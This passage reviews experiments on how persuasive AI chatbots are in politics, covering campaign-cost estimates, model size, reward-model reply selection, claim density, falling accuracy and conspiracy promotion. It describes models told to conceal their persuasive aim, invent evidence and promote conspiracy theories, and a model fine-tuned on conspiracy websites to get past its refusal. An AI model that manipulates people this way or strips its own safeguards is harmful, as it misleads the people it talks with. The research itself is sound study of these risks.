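Their first experiment, in August 2025, had 12,988 participants and four models: Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4. The models argued either that undocumented immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition or that the federal minimum wage should not rise from $7.25 to $15 an hour. Some participants in the immigration half instead watched a 30- to 60-second video of a person arguing for the policy. The conversations raised support by 20.3 percentage points on average, and the video raised it by 13.5.

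The minimum-wage comparison is weaker because a technical fault made the human video show up as a blank page. Chen, Kalla and Le instead took the video's effect from their earlier study and reweighted it to match the new sample. On that basis, the video moved 5.9% of people to the opposing side and the chatbots moved 13.6%.

In that earlier study, chatbots did no better than videos. Chen, Kalla and Le conclude that newer models are more persuasive, which is a likely reason for the different results but not the only possible one. The chatbots in the newer study also had different instructions and wrote more than twice as much, a median of 614 words per conversation compared with 258 and 281 in the earlier experiments.

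For the second experiment, in November 2025, the researchers recruited 6,157 people and replaced three of the four models with newer versions. Each model now argued against whatever the participant believed. In half of the prompts, the researchers simply told the model to persuade, and in the other half they told it to rely on information, using the wording that had worked best in the 77,000-person study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues.

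| Model | Plain prompt (pp) | Information prompt (pp) | Both prompts (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 | 18.7 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 | 14.7 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 | 11.8 |

Chen, Kalla and Le rank Claude first, GPT and Gemini in the middle and Grok last. The last column supports that order, but it averages the results of two prompts that affected the models very differently. GPT-5 came first with the plain prompt and last with the information prompt. A developer or regulator who tested each model with only one prompt could therefore get a quite different ranking.

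The gaps between models ranked next to each other are also uncertain. In the minimum-wage half, where the estimates were most precise, Claude moved 16.7% of people and Grok 10.7%, each with a standard error of 1.4 points. That 6-point gap is too large to put down to chance, but Claude's lead of about 2 points over GPT-5 could be due to chance. In the first experiment, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4 were almost level on immigration, and Grok moved slightly more people than GPT-4.1 on the minimum wage.

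The models argued one side as asked in every conversation in the first experiment and in all but one in the second. In that one, Claude discussed both sides. Guardrails, the restrictions that make a model refuse certain requests, evidently did not cover one-sided argument about ordinary policy questions. This is unsurprising, because people ask for such arguments for legitimate reasons, including debate practice and speechwriting. But a campaign would not have needed any special technique to get these models to argue the same way.

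### Signing petitions and giving money

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots could get people to do something that requires slightly more of them than moving a slider on a survey. They recruited 14,779 British adults for two preregistered experiments, in September 2025 and March 2026, and randomly assigned each person one of eight real petitions. The causes included nuclear disarmament, electoral reform and the treatment of pigs on farms.

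The model tried to persuade the participant to sign and was instructed not to reveal this purpose. The control group talked with a model about a neutral topic such as recycling. After about seven minutes of conversation, participants could open the petition page, enter their name and email address, agree to receive updates from the organization and sign. The researchers counted only people who completed every step.

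| Action | Effect, September 2025 | Effect, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signing the petition | +12.8 pp | +19.7 pp |
| Leaving charity money with the petition's organization instead of redirecting it | +11.3 pp | not measured |
| Choosing the organization to receive a £0.25 donation | not measured | +6.1 pp |
| Giving away part of the study bonus | +4.9% of the bonus (about £0.08) | not measured |
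| Clicking repeatedly to raise money, up to 100 clicks | +2.3 clicks | not measured |

The clicking result was no longer statistically significant when a petition about child poverty was excluded. The petition result held in both experiments and across the causes. It is unclear how much of it came from the model's arguments, because the chatbot urged the treatment group to sign, while the control group only saw the offer on the screen. A third group, in which the chatbot asked for a signature without arguing for it, would have separated the effect of the arguments from the effect of being asked.

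Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the versions of the chatbot that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. In the first experiment, the researchers combined five models with three kinds of instructions to make 15 versions. The correlation between a version's effect on support for the petition and its effect on signing was 0.05, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Across the eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment, the correlation was 0.18.

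Information seems to be the main reason for the mismatch between attitudes and signing. People changed their attitudes most after conversations they said had taught them a lot, but those conversations did not produce more signatures. In the second experiment, giving facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes, yet it raised signing by only 16.2 points, the least of the eight. Helping people plan when and how to act raised it by 21.2 points, and leading them through a series of small commitments raised it by 20.6. A version that could choose among all the strategies raised it most, by 23.7.

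Hackenburg and colleagues explain this with a familiar distinction in politics between persuasion, which changes the minds of people who disagree, and mobilization, which gets people who already agree to act. Attitudes changed mostly among participants who had not supported the petition beforehand, while the effect on signing was concentrated among those who had. A supporter of electoral reform may need someone to suggest signing a petition now, but does not need more facts about voting systems.

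The evidence for a difference in mechanism is stronger than the evidence for no correlation at all. With only 15 versions, a measured correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, and with eight strategies the range is wider. The strategies also differed little in how many signatures they produced, which makes any relationship hard to detect. But the same data showed a strong correlation between learning and attitude change, 0.87 in the first experiment, so the design could detect a strong relationship. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) changed its method in response to the result. In an experiment with real donations, it instructed the model to explain what a donation would achieve.

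### Comparing a conversation with an advertisement

Political scientists often compare new forms of persuasion with campaign advertising, which has small measured effects. In *The small effects of political advertising are small*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign on 34,000 Americans. The average advertisement moved a candidate's rating by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It changed vote choice by 0.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero even in a study of that size.

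Waldron describes the 3.9-point shift toward Harris as roughly four times the effect of advertisements in the 2016 and 2020 elections. Roughly converting the average advertising effect in Coppock and colleagues to a 0 to 100 scale gives about 1.2 points, which would make the conversation a little over three times as effective. The 3.9-point figure also covers only Trump voters who discussed policy, while the advertising average includes both supporters and opponents. Vargiu and Nai estimate the effect of the American conversations at around 2 to 3 points, about twice the converted figure.

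The comparison by Chen, Kalla and Le is more reliable because the participants in their immigration experiment came from the same sample and answered the same question. The conversations had 1.5 times the effect of the video. This supports the limited conclusion that, among people paid for their attention, one completed conversation with a 2025 model has a larger immediate effect on opinion than one completed viewing of a short advertisement.

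These experiments do not establish that conversation is more persuasive per minute than advertising. A seven-minute chat lasts as long as fourteen 30-second advertisements, and none of the experiments showed anyone that many. Chen, Kalla and Le also took no later measurements, so their results do not show whether the chatbot's advantage would have lasted until an election.

The comparison is even less informative about how many votes a campaign could win. An advertisement can reach people who never chose to hear from the candidate, but a chatbot can persuade only people who start a conversation and continue it. In the experiments, participants were paid to do this. Ethan Porter, a disinformation researcher at George Washington University, told Myers and Rosenbluth that it would be "very hard to persuade people even to engage" outside a study. Tappin argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion,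 Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that, for digital media in general, total impact depends on how many people receive a message as well as on how much it moves each of them.

### What it costs to persuade one person

In their 2025 framework paper, Chen and colleagues estimated the cost of persuading one person by dividing the cost of reaching someone by the probability that this person changes sides. In their immigration experiment, the chatbot and a three-minute video of a teacher each still had an effect of about 5 percentage points after five weeks, so the researchers used that figure as the starting point for both methods.

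For the video, they assumed that an ordinary YouTube advertisement would have only 1% of the effect measured in the survey, because viewers at home pay less attention. That is an effect of 0.05 percentage points, or one person in 2,000. At $50 per thousand views, 2,000 views cost $100.

For the chatbot, they tried to recruit people themselves. They spent $199.74 on Meta advertisements that invited people to chat, and got 55 conversations. Including $0.05 for the model, each conversation cost $3.68. With an effect of 5 percentage points, changing one person's position takes 20 conversations, or about $74.

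| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed effect (pp) | Cost per persuaded person |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chat, recruited through Meta | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chat, recruited through Meta with a $1 payment | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chat, recruited through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

The chatbot looks cheaper mainly because Chen and colleagues, as they acknowledge, assumed that the advertisement would keep only 1% of its measured effect outside a survey while the conversation would keep all of its effect. The 1% figure was the lowest estimate from a panel of 12 experts, whose median estimate was 14%. With the median, the advertisement would cost about $7 per persuaded person. If the advertisement stays at 1% but the conversation keeps half its measured effect, the chatbot's cost rises to between $96 and $147, and most or all of its advantage disappears.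 Some reduction in the conversation's effect seems warranted, since the people who came from Meta were less willing to engage with the chatbot than the paid participants on Prolific.

These prices are also for winning a person's support for an immigration policy, although Chen and colleagues call that support a vote. A person who comes to favor in-state tuition for undocumented immigrants may still vote for the same candidate as before.

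Scale is a further obstacle. Prolific had about 110,000 active users in the United States, so a campaign that talked with all of them would persuade about 5,500. A month of YouTube advertising could reach 42 million people and persuade about 21,000, even with the 1% assumption. A campaign on Meta could in theory persuade more people, 57,000 if its paid offer reached 130 million adults, but very few people who see such an offer accept it. In the trial, 8,253 people saw the offer and 73 of them wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. An effect of 5 percentage points on those 73 averages about 0.04 points across everyone who saw the offer, slightly less than Chen and colleagues assumed for a single YouTube advertisement.

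## What makes a model persuasive, and whether accuracy matters

Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok differ in size, training data and much else, so ranking them cannot show why one is more persuasive than another. To find out, researchers have to change one thing at a time. They looked at size early on because language models had become better at many other tasks as they grew, and people in the AI industry had warned that larger models might also be more persuasive.

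### Model size and single messages

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, measured how a model's size affects its persuasiveness, using short texts that participants read but could not reply to. They compared 24 models by their number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. Twenty-two of the models, ranging from 70 million to 72 billion parameters, had open weights, so anyone can download the parameters and train them further. The other two were the commercial models GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. The researchers gave all the open models the same final training, on 10,000 examples of following instructions, so that differences in this training would not distort the comparison.

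Each model wrote three messages of about 200 words on each of ten American policy issues, for a total of 720. In April and May 2024, each of 25,982 American adults read one of these messages, a message by a human writer, or nothing, and then gave their opinion.

A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 points. The effect grew with the natural logarithm of the parameter count:

effect = constant + 1.26 × ln(parameters).

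A tenfold increase in parameters therefore adds 1.26 × ln(10), or about 2.9 points. Going from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters adds as much as going from 10 billion to 100 billion, although the second step requires ten times as many new parameters. In a direct comparison, Claude 3 Opus was not significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, which has 7 billion parameters. None of the models was significantly more persuasive than the human messages.

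A curve that flattens even faster at the top fitted the data slightly better. On that curve, a model with 3 trillion parameters would beat one with 300 billion by less than 1 point. But this extrapolates far beyond the data, and a curve that fitted only somewhat worse would allow a gain of about 5 points. The researchers also had to guess the sizes of the two commercial models, though other guesses gave similar results.

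The flattening probably occurs because the largest models have no room left to improve at writing coherent messages. Hackenburg and colleagues scored the messages on whether they were legible, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. Models that often failed at these things persuaded nobody, and the largest models already had perfect scores. Once the researchers adjusted for these scores, model size no longer made a significant difference. However, they did not assign coherence at random, so something else that improves with size could explain the result.

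Early studies also found little benefit from tailoring a message to its reader. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, gave GPT-4 participants' personal data, and the messages it wrote were no more persuasive than untargeted ones. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear advantage for tailored or interactive messages. But small samples can easily miss a difference of a point or two. The next study was large enough to detect one.

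### Dialogue, scale and personalization

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025, reports three experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues ran with British adults between December 2024 and May 2025. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The team tested 19 models on 707 political issues. The total of 76,977 participants counts some people more than once; 42,357 different people took part.

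The average persuasive conversation moved opinion by about 9 points. The table shows how much each change to the model or its instructions added.

| What the researchers changed | Comparison | Added effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Scale | Ten times as much computation in training | 1.6 |
| Developer's own post-training | GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 |
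| Selection of replies by a reward model | Open-weight models | 2.3 |
| Selection of replies by a reward model | Commercial models | 0.6 |
| Prompt | Facts and evidence instead of a basic prompt | 2.3 |
| Personalization | Personal information instead of none | 0.4 |

The comparison of formats used GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. Messages by these models moved opinion by 6.1 and 6.9 points, and conversations were about 50% more persuasive than messages. This is much stronger evidence than the null result of Argyle and colleagues, at least for the immediate effect, but the results were different a month later.

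| First conversation in the first experiment | Effect right afterwards (points) | Effect one month later (points) | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation with GPT-4o | 8.8 | 3.2 | 36% |
| Message by GPT-4o | 6.1 | 3.0 | 50% |

Hackenburg and colleagues emphasize that part of the conversation's effect lasted, and 42% of it did in a second set of conversations. But after a month the message did almost as well as the conversation, and the conversation's lead had shrunk by a statistically significant amount. The estimate for the message is imprecise (1.5 to 4.5 points), so the conversation may have kept a small lead. Even so, its large initial advantage is weak evidence of which format would change more minds by polling day.

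The researchers measured scale by the computation used to train each model, and found that persuasion rose 1.6 points with every tenfold increase. Among open-weight models with identical final training, the gain was 1.8 points. Among models whose developers had done their own final training, it was only 0.3 points, with a range from −1.2 to 1.9, so scale made no reliable difference there.

The two versions of GPT-4o suggest why. The August 2024 version moved opinion by 8.6 points and the March 2025 version by 11.8, although Hackenburg and colleagues believe both came from equally large training runs. In a direct comparison across all conditions in the third experiment, the newer version moved opinion by 3.5 points more than the older one. That exceeds the 3.2-point gain their curve predicts for a model with a hundred times the computation. They attribute the difference to post-training, the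 further training a developer gives a base model. That is the most plausible explanation, but OpenAI does not disclose enough about either version for outsiders to rule out other changes.

Personalization had the smallest reliable effect in the table. The researchers tried putting participants' initial ratings and reasons in the prompt, training models on conversations that included personal information, and using such information to select replies. In the second and third experiments, this information also covered age, gender, education, party and several other traits. The large sample made the average gain of 0.4 points statistically clear, but none of the three methods added as much as 1 point.

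The experiment measured what a model gains from knowing more about a person in advance. Participants in the "non-personalized" conversations could still explain their views, and the model could answer them, so the result does not show that responding to the individual has almost no effect. The result offers some reassurance to people who worry that a campaign will feed voters' personal data to a chatbot, but a chatbot may learn what it needs by asking.

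### Training a model to persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models specifically to persuade. One method, supervised fine-tuning, trained models to imitate 9,270 highly persuasive conversations from the first experiment. It increased persuasion by only 0.3 points, too little to distinguish from zero.

The other method leaves the persuading model as it is and adds a second model to choose among its replies. The researchers trained this second model, a version of GPT-4o they called a reward model, on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict, from a conversation up to any given point, how far the participant's opinion would move. In a new conversation, the persuading model writes 12 possible replies at every turn, or 20 in the third experiment. The reward model estimates how far each reply would move the participant's opinion, and the participant sees only the reply with the highest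 estimate.

The 51% figure in the abstract comes from this method. Llama-3.1-8B, a model small enough to run on a good laptop, moved opinion by 5.9 points without the reward model and 9.0 points with it, a gain of 3 points, or 51%. That put it about level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which moved opinion by 8.6 points in the same experiment. The much larger Llama-3.1-405B gained 2.1 points, or 28%.

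Commercial models gained much less, and nothing in the second experiment. Selecting among replies only helps if some are better than others, and Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that commercial models write more uniform replies. The 51% is the most that one weak model gained, so it is a poor guide to how much more persuasive a developer could make its best model, particularly since the researchers had no access to developers' own training methods.

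Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, came to almost the opposite conclusion about fine-tuning. They began with a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had already been further trained to refuse fewer requests. It still refused their persuasion prompt, so they trained it on conspiracy websites until it complied. They then fine-tuned it on persuasive arguments from a public Anthropic data set. Finally, they gave the model pairs of arguments for the same claim and trained it to prefer the one that had changed opinions more.

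The method for this last stage is called Identity Preference Optimization. Let m be the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the better argument relative to the worse one. The training minimizes

(m − 1/(2τ))²,

where τ is a constant that the researchers choose. The model thus learns to favor the better argument by a set margin, and the formula penalizes it for overshooting as well as for falling short.

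In the experiment, 835 Americans each read texts on ten political questions.

| Text | Average change in attitude (study's own scale) |
|---|---|
| One sentence stating the position | 0.056 |
| Model trained on conspiracy websites | 0.103 |
| Same model after persuasive fine-tuning | 0.178 |
| Same model after preference training as well | 0.185 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 |

Fine-tuning raised the effect by 0.30 standard deviations, and preference training added no measurable gain. But the comparison favors fine-tuning, because it started from a model that had just been trained on conspiracy websites and was easy to improve on. Preference training also reused the data from the previous stage, so the model had little new to learn from it.

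More seriously, Dalmiere and colleagues did not preregister the study, which they attribute to an oversight, and the data violated several assumptions of the planned analysis. GPT-4's personalized arguments also did no better than a single sentence, whereas GPT-4 Turbo was among the most persuasive models in the single-message study. A supplementary regression gives GPT-4 an advantage of 0.127 over the single sentence at a typical starting attitude, although the averages in the table are practically identical. Until someone resolves that discrepancy, the much larger British study is the better guide to what post-training can do.

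Much of the British study needed only commercial APIs. The researchers used them to compare prompts, add personal information, test GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, and request several replies at each turn. They also built the reward model through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which lets customers train a version of GPT-4o without receiving its weights. They needed open weights to give models of different sizes identical final training and to fine-tune the models that did the persuading. They also used Isambard-AI, a national computing facility that many university departments could not easily use.

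### Prompts and the number of claims

The researchers randomly assigned each conversation one of eight prompts. Most of these drew on a theory of persuasion, such as moral reframing, which ties a policy to the listener's own values, or deep canvassing, in which the persuader first gets the listener to talk at length about their views. The basic prompt just told the model to be as persuasive as it could.

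Across the three experiments, a prompt that asked for facts and evidence worked best, beating the basic prompt by the 27% reported in the abstract. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than the basic prompt. Hackenburg and colleagues note that these strategies may be less effective when a chatbot uses them, since people may not believe it has empathy, so the result doesn't show that human canvassers should give them up.

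To see what the successful prompts had in common, the researchers used GPT-4o to count the fact-checkable claims in about 91,000 conversations, and found 466,769. Two professional fact-checkers counted the claims in 198 messages by hand, and their counts correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.87. The table shows the results for the first experiment's second set of conversations, which were all with GPT-4o.

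| Prompt | Claims per conversation | Effect compared with basic prompt (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Facts and evidence | 8.0 | +2.7 |
| Techniques from parliamentary debate | 3.9 | +1.1 |
| Free choice of strategies | 3.4 | +0.9 |
| What other people think | 3.3 | +0.2 |
| Storytelling | 2.2 | +0.8 |
| Basic | 1.6 | 0 |
| Moral reframing | 1.0 | −0.3 |
| Deep canvassing | 0.9 | −0.7 |

Claim density, the number of claims per conversation, was correlated with persuasiveness here and in most other comparisons. Pooling the experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that each additional claim was associated with 0.3 points more persuasion. The reward model tended to select replies with more facts, even without instructions to favor them. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation with the facts prompt and fewer than 10 with other prompts.

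Newer models may make even more claims per message. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes 1,500 conversations in which a newer model received the same persuasion prompt as in the British study and discussed 60 of the same political positions. It made 2.0 claims per message, compared with 0.7 in the earlier study. The newer model is the likely explanation, but the two studies were not run under identical conditions.

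### What claim counts can prove about cause

The researchers assigned the prompts at random, so the facts prompt caused more persuasion than the basic one. They did not assign the number of claims, which resulted from the prompt. A model that has to provide evidence may also write longer replies, organize them better or sound more confident.

The difference affects the estimate of how much each claim persuades. In the table above, the facts prompt added 6.4 claims and 2.65 points, or 0.41 points per claim. If better organization accounted for 1 of those points, each claim would add only (2.65 − 1) ÷ 6.4, or 0.26 points. If better organization and a confident tone explained the whole gain, the claims would add nothing, and the correlation would be the same.

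Hackenburg and colleagues also predicted the number of claims in each conversation from its model, prompt and training, then used this prediction to explain changes in opinion. The predicted number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation between conditions, and 75% among commercial models. However, this method cannot separate the effect of the claims from the effects of other features that the same models and prompts share.

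The correlation across prompts was 0.77, but it is uncertain because there were only eight prompts, and the plausible range runs from 0.09 to 0.99. Some comparisons also go against it. In the first set of conversations, the debate prompt was more persuasive than the facts prompt, although it produced fewer claims (5.7 versus 8.9). In the later comparison by Chen, Kalla and Le, an information prompt nearly halved GPT-5's persuasive effect.

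Other evidence makes it more likely that claims contribute to persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, claims predicted persuasion better than word count did, which is evidence against length being the whole explanation. Claim density also predicted which human persuaders did best. When Costello and colleagues removed the evidence from their debunking conversations, most of the effect disappeared. But their short version, which had fewer claims, worked at least as well as the standard one, so adding claims does not always increase persuasion.

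Even if claims do persuade, they could do so in different ways. Each one might add a little weight. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person. Or people might take the number of claims as a sign of a strong case without thinking much about any of them. Only the last would leave people especially open to persuasion by many weak arguments, and the data in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* are not enough to determine which explanation is right. A cleaner experiment would remove claims from otherwise identical replies. One of the contests with human persuaders came closer to this by slowing the AI down.

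### Accuracy falls as persuasion rises

Hackenburg and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate the accuracy of each claim from 0 to 100. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with those of the human fact-checkers. The researchers counted claims that scored above 50 as accurate, and 81% of claims did. This share was lower where models were most persuasive.

| Model | Accurate claims, facts prompt | Accurate claims, other prompts |
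|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 72% | 82% |

Selecting replies with the reward model reduced the Llama models' accuracy by 2 percentage points. The newer, more persuasive version of GPT-4o was about 13 points less accurate than the older one. Fine-tuning, however, made models about 5 points more accurate without making them reliably more persuasive. GPT-4.5's accuracy with the same prompt differed by 16 points between experiments, so these percentages depend on the experiment as well as the model.

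The researchers then estimated how persuasive a chatbot could be if someone combined everything that worked. They used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations expected to be most persuasive, based only on their experimental conditions. These conversations moved opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start. They averaged 22.5 claims, of which 30% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% in an average conversation.

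False claims do not appear to persuade better than true ones. Once the researchers took the total number of claims into account, more inaccurate claims were not associated with more persuasion. In some conversations, they also told Llama-3.1-405B to use made-up information. Its effect was 0.7 points smaller than with the ordinary facts prompt, a difference that could be due to chance. Errors seem to be a by-product of having to keep producing facts, because a model may run short of sound ones.

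The instruction to fabricate was a weak test, though, because it raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. If false claims work as well as true ones, participants were evidently not filtering them out. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the number of all claims, as one would expect if people could not tell during the conversation which claims were false.

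### Arguing for and against a conspiracy theory

Conspiracy theories are often false, so they allow a more direct test of whether the truth is more persuasive than the 707 political issues do, most of which have no true side. Earlier experiments had shown that models can talk believers out of such theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello and colleagues had models argue both for and against them.

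Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it between 25 and 75. The researchers then randomly assigned a model to argue for or against the theory. Because everyone started near the middle and the model's side was random, differences between believers and skeptics could not distort the comparison. No group had an unrelated conversation, so the results are simply changes in belief from before the conversation to after it.

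The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o whose guardrails researchers had removed through further training. The second used the standard version. In both, the prompt permitted the model to invent evidence. The third also used the standard version, but the prompt instructed it to "always use accurate and truthful arguments".

| Version of GPT-4o | Rise in belief, AI argues for (points) | Fall in belief, AI argues against (points) | False claims, for | False claims, against |
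|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrails | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard, told to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

In the first two experiments, arguing for the truth was no more persuasive on average than arguing for the theory. Standard guardrails made little difference, since GPT-4o argued for the theory in 97% of conversations with or without them. Participants thought the model that promoted the theory gave stronger arguments and more new information, perhaps because they had usually heard the official account before.

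Arguments against the theory did produce large changes of mind more often. In the first experiment, they moved 16% of people by at least 40 points, compared with 7% for arguments in favor. It seems easier to make someone a little more suspicious than to make them a firm believer.

Asking the model to be accurate cut its ability to promote conspiracies by almost two-thirds and did not significantly weaken its arguments against them. In 15% of the conversations, the model did not argue for the theory as instructed, often because it began with accurate facts and ended up rebutting the theory. Belief fell by 14 points in those conversations. These figures imply that these conversations account for about half of the drop in the model's ability to promote conspiracies. The rest came from conversations in which the model still argued for the theory, but less effectively.

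This third experiment had no preregistration of its own, and it recruited its participants separately, so people were not randomly assigned between it and the second experiment. Its participants were about 11 years younger on average. But age did not reliably predict how much people's views shifted, and the drop is large enough that the difference in samples probably doesn't explain it.

Even the accurate version raised belief by 4.6 points, because a model can mislead people with true statements. It can mention a suspicious detail and leave out the ordinary explanation, or place two facts side by side to suggest a connection. Costello and colleagues found that in the quarter of promotional conversations with the highest accuracy scores, belief rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment, 11.5 in the second and 5.1 in the third. Checking claims one at a time would therefore miss much of the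 problem.

### Corrections and refusals

After the second rating, participants who had heard arguments for a theory learned that the AI might have misled them. They then talked with another copy of GPT-4o, which had the full transcript and rebutted each false claim. One participant had started at 49 on the theory that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behavior. The first conversation raised the rating to 99, and the correction brought it down to 10.

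On average, the correction in the first experiment lowered belief by 19 points, leaving people about 6 points below where they had started. In the second, they ended 3 points below. This shows that such a new belief is not hard to reverse within minutes. Outside an experiment, people seldom receive an immediate correction from someone who knows exactly which false claims they heard, and the study did not test corrections made weeks later.

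The fourth experiment, with 1,272 participants, compared four of the most advanced models at the time. The prompt again allowed them to invent evidence.

| Model | Conversations in which it argued for the theory as instructed | False claims when told to argue for | Change in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | +16.1 |
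| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 openly refused in 16% of the conversations and argued against the theory in another 63%, which is why belief fell. A capable model can evidently resist this kind of instruction, but the other three complied, so greater capability alone does not produce resistance. There is also no sign in the table that lying more makes a model more persuasive. Of the three models that complied, Claude raised belief the most and made the fewest false claims, though this is only suggestive because the models differ in many other ways.

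Costello and colleagues also asked participants in this experiment to write a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they were to share it. The truth had an advantage on this measure. After people heard arguments against the theory, the proportion willing to post in support of it fell by 24 percentage points, and the proportion willing to post against it rose by 22. Arguments for the theory raised willingness to post in support by about 9 points with both Claude and Grok, but neither increase was statistically significant.

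People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately suspect, because sharing something false can embarrass them. The posts were imaginary because having people spread conspiracy theories for a study would have been unethical. Real users also see how others respond to their posts, and approval from people who share a suspicion could easily make them less cautious.

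## Contests between models and human persuaders

Most of the experiments so far compared a chatbot with an unrelated chat, a list of facts or a short video. To learn whether a model persuades better than a person, researchers have to give a person the same chat window, topic and amount of time. The result depends on who that person is and how hard they try. An early contest was a weak test because it used survey workers paid a flat fee. The most demanding one so far used world champion debaters competing for prizes of up to £1,000.

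### GPT-4 against other survey participants

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, recruited 900 Americans between December 2023 and April 2024 for short text debates. They randomly varied whether the opponent was GPT-4 or another participant, whether the opponent received personal data about the person they were debating, and whether the topic was one on which people held weak, moderate or strong opinions. They ran 50 debates for each of the 12 combinations. The working paper, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), gives an example of each kind of topic: whether the penny should stay in circulation, whether scientists should experiment on animals, and whether colleges should consider race in admissions.

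Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before they knew which side they would argue. The software then randomly assigned them one side and their opponent the other. Both had four minutes for an opening argument, three for a rebuttal and three for a conclusion. Participants then rated their agreement again.

The personal data came from a short survey on gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. When GPT-4 received these facts, its prompt included an instruction to "astutely use this information" to make its arguments more convincing.

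Salvi and colleagues reversed the ratings where necessary so that a higher number always meant closer agreement with the opponent. They then compared each group with people who had debated a human who had no personal data about them.

| Opponent | Has personal data | Change in the odds of closer agreement | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | yes | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 | no | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
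| Human | yes | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

Only the estimate in the first row is clearly different from zero. Without personal data, GPT-4 was about as persuasive as the human participants, though the interval is wide and does not rule out a substantial lead.

### How an 81.2% rise in odds becomes 64.4%

The paper also presents its main result as a share, reporting that personalized GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time. Among people who began with the same opinion, the odds of finishing above any given cutoff on the five-point scale were 1.812 times as high after a debate with personalized GPT-4 as after a debate with a human. The odds are the probability of finishing above the cutoff divided by the probability of not doing so.

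Now take one person from each group and keep only the pairs in which exactly one of the two finished above the line. The share of those pairs in which it was GPT-4's partner is

1.812 ÷ (1.812 + 1) = 0.644.

The same calculation on the ends of the confidence interval gives 56% (1.260 ÷ 2.260) and 72% (2.607 ÷ 3.607), so the data are compatible with anything from a slight advantage to a very large one.

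The calculation leaves out ties, which can be common. Suppose that 30% of people who debate a human finish above the line. Multiplying their odds by 1.812 gives about 44% for people who debate GPT-4. If we randomly paired 100 people from each group, only the person who debated GPT-4 would be above the line in about 31 pairs, and only the person who debated a human in about 17. The other 52 or 53 pairs would be ties. GPT-4 would come out ahead in 64% of the pairs that are not ties, but in 31% of all pairs.

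The 64% figure for GPT-4 compares people in different debates, and it applies only to the version with personal data. No debate had a winner, so it is wrong to say that GPT-4 won 64% of its debates. Salvi and colleagues include the condition "given that they were not equally persuasive", but others tend to omit it when they cite the result. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots*, for example, describes GPT-4 as more persuasive than a human opponent 64.4% of the time and does not mention ties.

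### The correction on personalization

Because of a calculation error, the original paper also reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with personal data than without it (P = 0.04). In *Author Correction* (September 2026), Salvi and colleagues put the difference at +48.7%, with an interval from −2.9% to +127.6% and a P value of 0.07. They now write that this comparison alone cannot establish that personalization helps.

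The estimate is still large, so the study does not show that personal data are useless either. But Hackenburg and colleagues later found a gain of just 0.4 points in a sample many times larger, and theirs is the better estimate. The 2025 result shows only that personalized GPT-4 beat people who had little reason to try hard, since each earned about $3.15 whether or not they persuaded anyone.

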